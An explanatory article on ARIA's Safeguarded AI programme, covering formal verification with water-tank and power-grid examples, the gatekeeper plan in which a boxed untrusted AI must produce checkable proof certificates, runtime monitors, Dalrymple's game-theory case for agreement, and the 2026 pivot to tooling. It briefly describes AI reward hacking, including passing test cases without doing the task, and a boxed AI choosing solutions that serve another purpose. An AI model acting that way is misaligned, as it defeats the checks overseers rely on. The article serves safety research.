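# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: aims, funded work, changes of course and results

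## What ARIA is, and what a formal guarantee is

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science and engineering. The programme works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a system meets a written specification. When it began in 2024, ARIA wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas such as electricity grids under mathematical safety guarantees. Since late 2025 it has concentrated on tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software, models and control systems.

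### ARIA and its Programme Directors

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* established ARIA as a body corporate, a legal person that can own property, borrow money and form companies in its own name. The Act became law on 24 February 2022, and ministers brought its founding clause into force on 25 January 2023. ARIA is not a servant or agent of the Crown and has no Crown immunity. The responsible Secretary of State funds ARIA through grants, appoints its chair and can give it binding directions on grounds of national security. Its accounts go each year to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's auditor, and then to Parliament.

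Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring significant benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency before February 2032, ten years after the Act became law, so it has time to fund projects that fail.

One Programme Director leads each ARIA programme. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the post as an appointment of typically three years, with a possible two more, for someone who steps away from their usual work. ARIA took the model from ARPA, the American defence research agency now named DARPA, where ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to work. According to ARIA's *How we're working*, a director's first job is to define an "opportunity space", an area of research that ARIA thinks likely to yield breakthroughs. The area has to be very important to society, have received too little attention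 for its importance, and be ready for new people or money. The director then writes a thesis stating what the programme will try to make possible and why, opens calls for proposals, and picks a portfolio of teams. Safeguarded AI started in a space called Mathematics for Safe AI and is now in another, Trust Everything, Everywhere.

ARIA calls anyone it funds a "Creator". According to ARIA's *How we work*, a Creator can be a single researcher, a university group, a startup or a large organisation. ARIA keeps no intellectual property in the work and takes no equity. The theory teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include independent researchers, such as David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, and groups at Oxford, York and Pisa. ARIA marks each project as active or closed.

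Directors stay involved after projects are funded, and ARIA expects them to cut projects that are not working and put more behind the promising ones. In November 2025 David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" and was the first director of Safeguarded AI, cancelled a whole funding competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled thinking that the competition would probably produce no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive of the time agreed during a call. A thesis at ARIA is therefore provisional, and a fair account of the programme has to note which thesis was in force when a team received its money.

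### A guarantee for a water tank

Formal verification aims to prove that a system cannot behave in ways its specification forbids. ARIA (2026) described it in much the same way in a call for cybersecurity proposals. A very small system can show how such a proof works and where it can go wrong.

Take a water tank that supplies a village. The level x is a whole number of units. At 0 the taps run dry, and at 4 the tank overflows. Once a minute a controller reads the level and sets the pump for the next minute: on if x is 1 or less, off otherwise. A running pump adds 2 units a minute. The village draws d units a minute, where d is 0 or 1 and nobody can predict which. Write u = 1 when the pump is on and u = 0 when it is off. Then

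next level = x + 2u − d.

This equation, with the two permitted values of d, is the **world model**, an explicit mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings can behave, with its uncertainty stated. The **specification** is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Here, if the tank starts at level 2, it must never reach 0 or 4.

Testing the controller would mean running the tank for a day or a month and watching. A proof has to cover every possible sequence of draws for all time, and there are infinitely many. The trick is to find a set of states that the system can never leave. Try the levels 1, 2 and 3:

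| Level now | Pump | Next level if the village draws nothing | Next level if it draws one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | off | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | off | 3 | 2 |

The starting level, 2, is in the set, and so are all six possible next levels. The level therefore starts in the set and stays there from each minute to the next. Since 0 and 4 are not in the set, the level never reaches them. Mathematicians call this argument induction.

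Now suppose the real pump has a worn relay and keeps running for one minute after the controller switches it off. One night the level is 1, the pump comes on, nobody draws water and the level rises to 3. The controller switches the pump off, but it adds 2 more units in the extra minute, and the tank overflows whether or not anyone opens a tap. The proof contains no mistakes, but it assumes that the pump stops at once, so it does not apply to the village's tank.

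The engineer first repairs the world model, whose states must now record both the level and whether the pump will keep running because the controller switched it on a minute ago. Tracing the possibilities with the same controller shows that the level can reach 5, so the engineer builds a taller tank that overflows at 6. The new specification is that the level stays between 1 and 5.

This time the proof can't use the set of all ten states with an acceptable level (five levels, each with or without the pump about to run on). One of those states is level 5 with the pump about to run on, and from there the tank overflows a minute later. A smaller set works, consisting of levels 1 to 5 with the pump at rest and levels 2 and 3 with the pump about to run on. These seven states have two possible draws each, which gives fourteen steps, and anyone can check on paper that every step ends inside the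 set.

The set of seven states is a **proof certificate**: a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check, and whose validity implies that the specification holds. ARIA's *Funded projects* uses the word in the same sense, for an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. Finding the set for the tank takes a few minutes. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, where quantities vary continuously and there are too many states to count, the search is the hard part. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives this as the reason to have AI do the search while keeping the checker small and trusted. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, she also allows broader specifications, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

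The tank example can include a limit of that kind. Suppose that in any given minute, whatever has happened before, the chance that the relay jams completely is at most one in a billion. The proof holds as long as the relay has not jammed. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of a flood or a dry tap within a year is at most 525,600 in a billion, or about 0.05%. The controller would pass if the village council had asked for less than one chance in a thousand. The one-in-a-billion figure is part of the world model, and someone needs good grounds for it.

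### Why an untrusted author can write a trusted proof

Checking the seven states took fourteen small sums, and none of them depended on who proposed the set. A careful engineer might have worked it out, or a careless or even hostile AI system might have guessed it after 999 wrong attempts. If the AI had proposed all ten states with an acceptable level, the check would have failed at level 5 with the pump about to keep running.

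The **proof kernel** is the small, trusted program that does this checking, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. For the tank, it could be a loop of a few lines. General-purpose proof assistants such as Lean have kernels that check long mathematical arguments by confirming that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or earlier steps. The kernel has to be small so that people can read it and satisfy themselves that it is correct. A proof can then be millions of lines long without anyone reading it.

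This matters especially for AI because a model that learns from automatic feedback often earns a good score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If the feedback is a set of test cases, the model can write a program that passes them but fails on others. Dalrymple argued in the ARIA interview that a trusted kernel is much harder to exploit, since the model must prove its program correct for all cases.

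The kernel is much harder to fool, but a proof can pass it and still be useless if the specification or world model is wrong. Suppose the village council had asked only that the tank never overflow. A controller that never starts the pump meets that specification. An AI could easily prove this and the kernel would accept the proof, but the village would have no water. The same problem arises if an AI writes its own world model and leaves out the worn relay. Once proofs are easy to produce, human effort shifts to the statements being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach this conclusion from commercial practice at the verification company Runtime Verification. They welcome AI proofs as a way of finding bugs, but say the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. The company sells help with these tasks, so it has an interest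 in that conclusion, but the tank example supports it.

The **trusted computing base** is everything that must be correct for a proved claim to hold in practice but is not itself proved. For the tank, this includes the kernel and the computer on which it runs, the world model, the specification, the level sensor, and the assumption that the control box runs the controller from the proof and not an older version. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search grows, and wants tools that help people audit them. Ammann also proposes monitoring a system while it runs, to check whether observations still fit the model. A monitor might have helped with the first tank. If the pump had lifted the level only from 1 to 2, and the village had drawn a unit in the following minute, the level would have risen to 3 with the pump supposedly off. The model rules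 that out, so the monitor could have raised the alarm before any water reached the floor. On the quiet night in the example, though, a monitor would have detected nothing wrong until the flood.

Large proofs by AI have the same structure. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic, working with a firm named Theorem, published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which reports that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because the proofs concern the compiled code, the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions. The specification is that a program started from one of 239 entry points exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The world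 model is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor (an open chip design) and the Linux operating system, with inputs under 64 megabytes. Within those limits the guarantee covers every input, which testing could not do. A library that calculates a wrong answer and then exits normally still meets the specification.

### Dates and area numbers

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced three technical areas and a first call for proposals. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that by spring 2025 nine teams had places in the third area, which was to try out the ideas on physical and operational systems. ARIA describes later changes on two pages that it keeps up to date, *Safeguarded AI* for the programme as a whole and a companion page for its funding calls.

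| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Original thesis | Ammann |
| Mid-2024 | Programme gets under way | Ammann |
| 2024 | First call for proposals, on theory | ARIA |
| By 10 April 2025 | Awards to nine teams for cyber-physical projects | University of Oxford |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA explains its change of course: no machine-learning area, more effort on tools | ARIA |
| By 30 April 2026 | Ammann replaces Dalrymple as director; cybersecurity becomes the main application | ARIA |
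| May 2026 | Second version of the thesis | Ammann |
| By late November 2026 | Awards to eight cybersecurity projects | ARIA |
| End of 2027 | Programme due to finish | Ammann |

The second thesis also changed the numbering. Technical Area 1 is now called Tooling instead of Scaffolding. The old Technical Area 2, for machine learning, is gone, and the old Technical Area 3, Applications, is the new Technical Area 2, with room for projects that involve only software. "Technical Area 2" therefore means the cancelled machine-learning area in a document from 2025, but Applications, which includes the cybersecurity projects, in one from the second half of 2026.

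## The aim: AI that acts only with a proof, and how the aim changed

ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's thesis for Safeguarded AI in February 2024, and he had revised it twice by August. Its central idea was the **gatekeeper**, which would let an AI system act only when a checked proof shows that the risk is within an agreed limit. In ARIA's launch announcement, Dalrymple compared the assurance he wanted to that of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

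Dalrymple claimed that people could build gatekeepers for useful tasks, and that a good demonstration would help rival AI developers agree to use powerful AI only through such gatekeepers. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 keeps most of the first, technical claim but drops most of the second, political one.

### Testing and proof

Before releasing an AI model, developers usually have evaluators put a finite list of questions to it and estimate how often the answers are unsafe, and have skilled "red teams" try to provoke an unsafe answer. Dalrymple accepted that both methods find faults, but said developers learn little from a clean result about the questions nobody asked. He added that users write programs that call a model repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any evaluation can sample. He wanted a claim that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the chance of an unsafe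 course of events is at most p per cent. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the water tank showed.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this preference into a general definition. Its seventeen authors include Ammann and Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who later served as the programme's scientific director. Under the definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe when a world model, a specification and a verifier together provide a quantitative safety guarantee for it. The verifier, which could be a proof kernel, establishes that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The specification must express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every effect relevant to the specification, and where the modellers are unsure, it should allow too many possibilities rather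 than too few.

Not every uncertainty comes with a probability. The relay had a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming, but nobody could give odds for how much water the village would draw, so the proof for the tank covered both possible draws. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by describing a class of things people might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. The model stays readable, but if the class is very wide, there may be no controller that meets the guarantee.

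One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper replies that a model can state its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. It also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because such an AI could hold its knowledge in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, while a gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit. The paper concedes that it may be hard to make a model both readable and accurate when it has to include human behaviour.

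They also rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). A few of the upper levels matter here:

- Level 9 gives a limit that the true risk cannot exceed, as long as the model is right.
- Level 8 searches through possible situations and can calculate how much it has left uncovered.
- Level 7 looks first where trouble seems likeliest and would cover everything if it ran for ever, but nobody can tell how far it has got.

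According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. But in his August 2024 revision, Dalrymple opened the machine-learning area, which had previously required sound limits, to levels 7 to 9. This let in more lines of research, but it also meant that a system could pass the gatekeeper based on an estimate.

### How the gatekeeper was to work

Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid wants an AI controller to decide how much power each station and battery supplies. Under Dalrymple's plan, which ARIA described most clearly in its funding call of April 2025, the work would go roughly like this:

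1. Grid engineers write a world model with the help of AI assistants of about human ability. The assistants read papers, spreadsheets and measurements and propose additions. People review every change, as programmers review each other's code.
2. The operator, the regulator and people who depend on the grid agree on a specification, including a limit on the probability of harm.
3. A much stronger AI, perhaps far beyond human ability, trains the controller. It works inside a secure box because it is unsafe to deploy directly. The training favours controllers that are easy to verify as well as good at the job.
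4. The boxed AI searches for a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification. A checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects it. A rejection can come with a counterexample, which goes back into the training.
5. A controller with an accepted certificate leaves the box and runs the grid, with a runtime monitor watching it and a simpler backup controller ready to take over.

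The assistants in step 1 are weaker than the AI in step 3 because people have to be able to follow what the assistants propose. A checker can reject a false proof, but it cannot detect what a world model leaves out, such as the tank's worn relay. ARIA also wanted certificates to show that a solution is unique, so that the boxed AI couldn't choose, from several that pass, the one that serves some other purpose.

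For step 5, Dalrymple pointed to a published design called the black-box simplex architecture. The village's taller tank, which overflows at 6, can illustrate it. In this example, the relay has been fixed, so the pump stops at once, and a neural network now decides when to pump in order to use cheap electricity. The old rule (pump on at level 1 or below, off otherwise) becomes the backup. A check like the one for the first tank shows that if the level starts between 1 and 5, this rule keeps it there.

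Before each of the network's decisions takes effect, the monitor computes which levels could result. At level 3 the network may pump, because the level can only become 4 or 5. At level 4 pumping could raise the level to 6, so the monitor blocks a decision to pump and the old rule runs the pump for that minute. The guarantee covers the network, the monitor and the backup together, so nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. The proof is again by induction: every step the monitor allows ends at a level the backup can handle.

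The backup gives up performance for safety. On the tank it ignores the price of electricity, and on a grid it would probably hold more power stations in reserve. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose backup has a shorter list of safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road, so it can still work in conditions for which engineers didn't verify the main system.

### What a bound of one in a million covers

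Suppose the grid controller's certificate proves that a grid starting an hour in a normal state has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the normal states, or of being blacked out by the controller, during that hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so adding up the hourly chances, as for the jammed relay, gives at most 8,760 in a million, or about 0.9% a year. The certificate has to cover leaving the normal states because each hour's guarantee applies only if the grid starts that hour in a normal state.

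An operator relying on trials alone would need about three million failure-free hours, roughly 340 years, to support the same hourly failure rate with 95% confidence.

The bound covers every pattern of demand and every fault that the world model allows. It does not cover kinds of fault that the engineers left out of the model, an intruder who replaces the control software, or harms that are not in the specification, such as higher bills. It also does not apply to any other AI system.

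Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the engineers think the grid model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any hour. The model then holds for the whole year with a probability of at least 99.1%, and the yearly limit on harm roughly doubles, to 1.7%. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability drops to 42%, and the same certificate is of very little use to the operator.

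The wording of the specification matters just as much. Dalrymple gave this as an example, here in words instead of logical symbols:

probability (someone comes to harm with the AI controller in charge, and the same person would not have come to harm if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

The test for harm runs the world model twice with the same weather, faults and demand, once with the AI controller and once without. A storm injury that happens in both runs doesn't count against the AI. But if the grid collapses without a controller, nearly everyone suffers in the comparison run, so hardly any harm from the AI counts and a terrible controller could pass. The operator's existing system would be a better baseline.

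### Why agreement was supposed to follow

Dalrymple aimed each technical area at a common doubt. Technical Area 1 was meant to show that people could formally specify safety in the real world, the machine-learning area that provably safe AI could compete economically, and the cyber-physical projects that people would use it even while ordinary AI was on sale. He expected that answering any one of these doubts would be valuable, and that answering all three would show a workable path to safe, powerful AI.

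The larger hope was for an agreement among the states and companies that build such systems. Dalrymple argued that they would have reason to make one, and to keep it, if a scientific consensus formed on four premises:

- Research can lead to a way of using frontier AI only inside systems that carry quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity against "rogue" AIs well enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
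- This would take "<15 years".
- Along the way it would bring economic benefits of ">5% of unconstrained AI's potential value".

Dalrymple backed the argument with a small game-theory model in which two rivals each choose either safe or mainstream development. A rival who wins the race with mainstream AI and no catastrophe scores 1, and the loser of that race scores 0.1. Both score 0 if there is a catastrophe. He put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if the outcome is mainstream AI and at 0.6% if it is safe AI. If only one rival chooses safety, that rival has a 5% chance of winning.

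Safe development scores less than 1 because it yields only a share α₀ of the possible gains for the first T years, and all of them afterwards. Gains in later years also count for less, at 5.33% a year, which was then the American central bank's interest rate. With γ = 1/1.0533, the fraction of total value that remains is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

With T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%, α is about 66%. Gains far in the future count heavily, so a small share in the early years can be enough. The table gives one rival's score. Dalrymple calculated the last row, and the other two follow from his formulas.

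| Situation | Years needed | Share of gains meanwhile | Both choose safety | One breaks the agreement alone | Both choose mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024, according to Dalrymple | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| How things would really stand after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

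Under the beliefs of 2024, two rivals who both choose safety do worse than two who race, so they have no reason to agree to choose safety. After a successful programme, a rival who expects the other to keep such an agreement does better by keeping it too. A rival who expects the other to cheat still does better by racing, because choosing safety alone scores less than 0.1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual trust and mutual distrust are both stable. Dalrymple therefore wanted the tools of Technical Area 1 to be open to all, so that rivals could check the certificates of each other's AI systems.

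The margin in the middle row is small. At exactly fifteen years and 5%, the formulas give 0.48 for keeping the agreement and 0.50 for breaking it, so Dalrymple's two thresholds are right at the edge of the region where cooperation holds.

The result depends even more on the 50% chance of catastrophe, a figure Dalrymple chose because it expressed the least confidence either way. Even in the most favourable row, with ten years and 16.9%, rivals would again do better by breaking the agreement if they thought mainstream AI had less than about a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe. The argument needed people to believe both that guarantees are practical and that mainstream AI is that dangerous. A demonstration on a power grid could persuade them of the first, but hardly of the second.

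### What counted as success in 2024

The programme had a more modest target. By its end, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain that AI decision support or autonomous control could improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations. Full deployment in that domain had to have a net present value "estimated to be billions of pounds". In the machine-learning area, a simulation would be enough if the certified controller outperformed uncertified ones. For the cyber-physical projects, he wanted an organisation to keep a real system in production, and ARIA's August 2024 call made operational use by 2028 a stretch goal.

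He also listed what makes an application suitable. Scientists should already understand the problem in principle, small errors in the starting data should not swamp the predictions, and there should be an existing method to compare against. Better control should also be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. That figure fits with the billions, since £200 million a year for ever, discounted at the 5.33% from the game model, is worth nearly £4 billion today. ARIA says balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so a 3% saving there would be enough.

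### What the 2026 thesis gives up

Ammann thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She no longer expects one and is turning the programme towards making society more resilient.

ARIA also dropped a premise about access to AI. When it moved its applications from cyber-physical systems to cybersecurity, it explained that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. The 2024 plan was to contain the most capable AI and release only proven products, which protects the public as long as others contain their AI too. An attacker with ordinary access to a strong model doesn't have to get past a gatekeeper. The international agreement was meant to solve that problem. Without it, protection has to come from making software, hardware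 and infrastructure harder to attack.

ARIA's evidence is mostly about how fast AI is improving. In an ARIA interview in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. Rapid progress doesn't by itself prove that dangerous models will be open to everyone, and ARIA named no model that had settled the question. Still, the new plan is safer, because well-protected infrastructure is useful whether or not developers keep their best models private, whereas the old plan depended on nearly all of them doing so.

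Rapid progress also removed the reason to train special models, so ARIA moved £18 million from the machine-learning area to the tools. Ammann wants an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs in many fields. The tools, originally meant to support the gatekeeper, are now the main product.

Verified software's role in the programme has also changed. In August 2024 ARIA left it out of the cyber-physical projects because the AI community already thought it possible and valuable, and ARIA's job was to change minds about what is possible. By November 2025 a verified firewall was Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration. He reasoned that results come faster in information technology and that the programme had less time to make a difference. Ammann notes that a DARPA project had shown that verified components could withstand determined attackers,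 even in a crewed helicopter, but that the work of proving grew steeply with the size of the system. She thinks AI can change that. The programme now has to show that proofs can take little enough work to be used widely, which is a different claim from the one ARIA set aside in 2024, that verified software is possible and valuable.

Much of the engineering remains the same. Ammann still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour has a certificate, but as one of several kinds of application. Others include planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees, and scientific models of the climate or epidemics. She suggests that proofs about scientific models may have to establish consistency instead of correctness, because scientists often don't know the true causal structure.

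### Paths to impact and measures of success

Ammann expects the programme to have an effect in three ways. The direct effect comes from the verified systems it pays for, which real users can compare with what they have now. The toolkit should also make formal verification cheaper for researchers, companies and AI laboratories, who may go on to build more important things than ARIA did. Finally, working examples may change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe they can ask for. This third route is what remains of the 2024 theory of change, and it still relies on demonstrations to change minds but no longer needs rivals to sign an agreement.

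| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main result by the end | AI that beats existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain | Credible examples of AI-enabled formal methods on consequential systems, and the toolkit behind them |
| Where | Cyber-physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, then richer systems, including cyber-physical ones |
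| Economic threshold | Billions of pounds in net present value from full deployment | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature deployment |
| Use in practice | An organisation keeps a system in production | Real users can evaluate the results; the largest applications come later, from others |
| Effect on the wider world | Scientific consensus on a path that takes under 15 years and yields over 5% of unconstrained AI's value | A lasting shift in what people think achievable, with no figure attached |

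The economic threshold has hardly changed, since hundreds of millions a year and billions in present value are about the same amount. The tests for use and influence are much looser. Anyone could have checked in 2028 whether a grid operator was running a gatekeeper, but people can disagree about which examples are "credible". However, ARIA can reach most of the 2026 goals with its own money and Creators, without waiting for governments.

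Ammann says she will judge progress by scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify, from simple programs to systems with physical parts, chance events and neural networks. Scale runs from toy examples to large pieces of software that stay verified while their owners change them and attackers probe them. She sets no target for either because nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and she plans to revise her idea of an ambitious result as AI improves.

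### What Ammann leaves open

In 2024 Dalrymple ended with practical questions, such as whether the UK could attract strong enough people for the machine-learning area. ARIA cancelled the competition for that area before it could find out. The questions Ammann lists in 2026 are broader.

She first asks how far the work depends on reliable AI systems. Her approach assumes that agents can do much of the labour without being trusted blindly. A proof kernel makes that assumption reasonable for proofs, but not for the specifications and world models that agents will also help to write. She therefore wants to keep monitoring whether methods for aligning AI hold up as it improves, and whether it is right to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

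Other questions concern what happens after 2027. Somebody will have to maintain the open-source tools, write their documentation and decide on standards. Companies that use verified components will modify and sell them, and each change can break the link between the proof and the product. Ammann does not yet know how to spread the results without weakening the assurance that makes them valuable. She also asks what new problems success would create, and how this investment can lead to further work instead of a narrow technical result.

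She plans to decide in the programme's final year whether formal methods have spread far enough beyond cybersecurity to justify another call for applications in 2027.

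## A common mathematical language for models of the world

Before the programme can verify anything, somebody has to write the world model. A model of a power grid needs several kinds of mathematics. Engineers describe the grid's frequency with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity is changing at every moment. They model a transformer that may break down as a Markov process, which jumps at random between states such as "working" and "broken", with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events happen, can represent repair crews and spare parts. They model the control software as an automaton, which has a finite list of modes and rules for switching between them.

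These descriptions do not fit together. Time is continuous in a differential equation and advances in steps in most automata, while a basic Petri net records only which events can follow which. Each kind of model also has its own software. To study the whole grid, engineers usually write extra code that passes numbers from one model to the next, and a proof about the equations does not cover that code. None of the four models covers an accident in which a dip in frequency trips a transformer and the control software then sends the power down a line that a crew is repairing.

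ARIA asked the theory teams in TA1.1 to find one language for writing all these models and joining them. It put this work first in its April 2024 call for proposals because most of the programme thesis depended on it. Ammann calls the goal a "meta-ontology", a common base for defining more specialised modelling languages. She compares it to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, a theory of data tables that led to the database language SQL.

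### What the language has to express

In its 2024 call, ARIA listed more than twenty kinds of model, including games between several players and large language models treated as probabilistic programs. It also asked for three ways of joining them. The language needs modes and transitions to describe systems such as a battery that switches between charging and discharging. It needs shared boundaries so that, for example, models of two regions of a grid use the same value for the power flowing through the line between them. The output of one model must also be able to feed another, since a demand forecast may determine how much a power station generates.

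The language should also let people state and check how two models of the same thing are related. One may simulate the other exactly, leave out some of its detail, or approximate it within a known error. When an engineer replaces a pump, only the part of the proof about that pump should need redoing. ARIA cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about how fast a computer could calculate with the description. There may therefore be no practical way to prove anything about a grid from its short description.

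The water tank had a handful of states, but a real water level can be any number within a range. Ammann wants to drop the usual assumptions that states are finite in number, separate from one another or describable by finitely many quantities. She requires only that the set of states be σ-compact, which means that countably many compact (roughly, closed and bounded) pieces cover it. The number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it. Some sets with infinitely many dimensions also qualify, such as the set of all infinite lists of readings between 0 and 1.

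The language must also handle both kinds of uncertainty from the tank example. The relay's one-in-a-billion chance of jamming is Bayesian uncertainty, which has a definite probability. Nobody could give odds on how much water the village would draw, and economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

Real systems mix the two. Suppose a cellar floods only if two pumps fail in the same year, and each pump's chance of failing is known only to be somewhere between 1% and 3%. If the failures are independent, the chance of a flood is at most 3% of 3%, or 0.09%. If nobody knows whether both pumps contain the same faulty part, the chance may be as high as 3%. ARIA suggested credal sets as a starting point. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. A guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set.

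Combining chance with free choice is awkward because the order of events matters. An opponent who calls a fair coin before the toss is right half the time, but one who sees the result first is always right. The language therefore has to represent what has happened before each choice.

### Boxes, wires and two kinds of arrow

Many of the teams use category theory, a branch of mathematics that began in 1945. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for following one arrow by another. The objects might be sets and the arrows functions, but the theory deals only with how the arrows combine. Ammann is betting on it because Petri nets, electronic circuits and the internal structure of computer programs are all diagrams in this sense. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who helped start applied category theory, gave another reason in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025): software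 built on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

The theory work centres on double categorical systems theory, which its developers also call the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. David Jaz Myers leads the project at Topos Research UK, the British branch of a mathematical institute in Berkeley. Matteo Capucci runs a companion project on logics that people could use to write specifications for such systems. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) start from the remark that "No one can quite agree on what a 'system' is". They ask what any theory of systems has to supply, without imposing a definition.

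1. **A system has an interface.** The tank's interface displays the level and accepts a draw of water. Nothing else about the tank matters to its surroundings.
2. **A wiring diagram joins interfaces.** It might send the tank's displayed level to the village, and the village's draw back to the tank. The diagram exists separately from the boxes, so engineers can use it again with any boxes that have the right interfaces.
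3. **Wiring boxes together gives another box.** Tank and village become one system with an interface of its own, which can be a part in a larger diagram.
4. **A map compares two systems.** It sends each state of one to a state of the other so that both move in step. Suppose a detailed model of the tank records the level and the temperature of the water. If temperature never affects the level, forgetting it is a map from the detailed model to the simple one.

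Besides simplifying a system, maps can describe its possible histories. A clock can be modelled as a system with states 0, 1, 2 and so on. A map from the clock to the tank assigns a level to each tick in a way that follows the tank's rules, which is exactly a possible history of the tank.

According to Libkind and Myers, the two most common earlier approaches described wiring but had no maps between systems. Baez and colleagues later added maps, but only between systems with identical interfaces. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis removed that restriction but required every interface to have an input side and an output side. An electrical terminal has neither, since current can flow both ways.

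Libkind and Myers use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) gives a simple example whose objects are sets. One kind of arrow is a function, and the other is a relation, such as "lives in" between people and cities. One function maps each person to their family, and another maps each city to its country. These functions and the relations "lives in" and "has a member in" form a square if, whenever a person lives in a city, their family has a member in that city's country. In a double category, a square represents this compatibility between the two kinds of arrow.

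For systems, the two kinds of arrow are wirings and maps. Suppose an engineer replaces the detailed models of a turbine and a battery with simple ones. If the simplifications agree at the wires, a square guarantees that the simple models wired together are a simplification of the detailed models wired together. Corfield, who has a grant in the programme, thinks this idea has become so common that the field's standard textbook, Fong and Spivak's *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), needs updating.

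The framework covers several ways of putting systems together:

- Automata, differential equations and Markov decision processes (Markov processes in which somebody chooses actions) send the output of one box to the input of another.
- Petri nets, and the stock-and-flow diagrams that epidemiologists use, fit together by gluing along shared parts.
- Systems that consist of equations, such as electrical circuits, join by sharing a variable, for instance the voltage at a common terminal.

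Libkind and Myers also give ways to translate one kind of system into another. A good translation gives essentially the same result whether an engineer connects the parts before or after translating them. This property is probably the most useful one for ARIA, since the grid engineer's models will stay in different notations.

The framework is still changing. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, recasts the 2025 construction in terms of a more general one. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) deals with the histories of systems that involve chance or free choice, for which a plain clock is not enough. According to a contributor to an online forum, the Category Theory Zulip (2026), the structure in the 2025 paper works well when all parts share one clock. If each part has its own clock,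 a modeller also has to say how to combine them, and a related structure works better. Substations and repair crews do not run on one clock, so a complete model of a grid would need this second structure.

### How guarantees combine

A method for combining models is most useful to the programme if it also combines proofs about them. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system has a contract consisting of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does.

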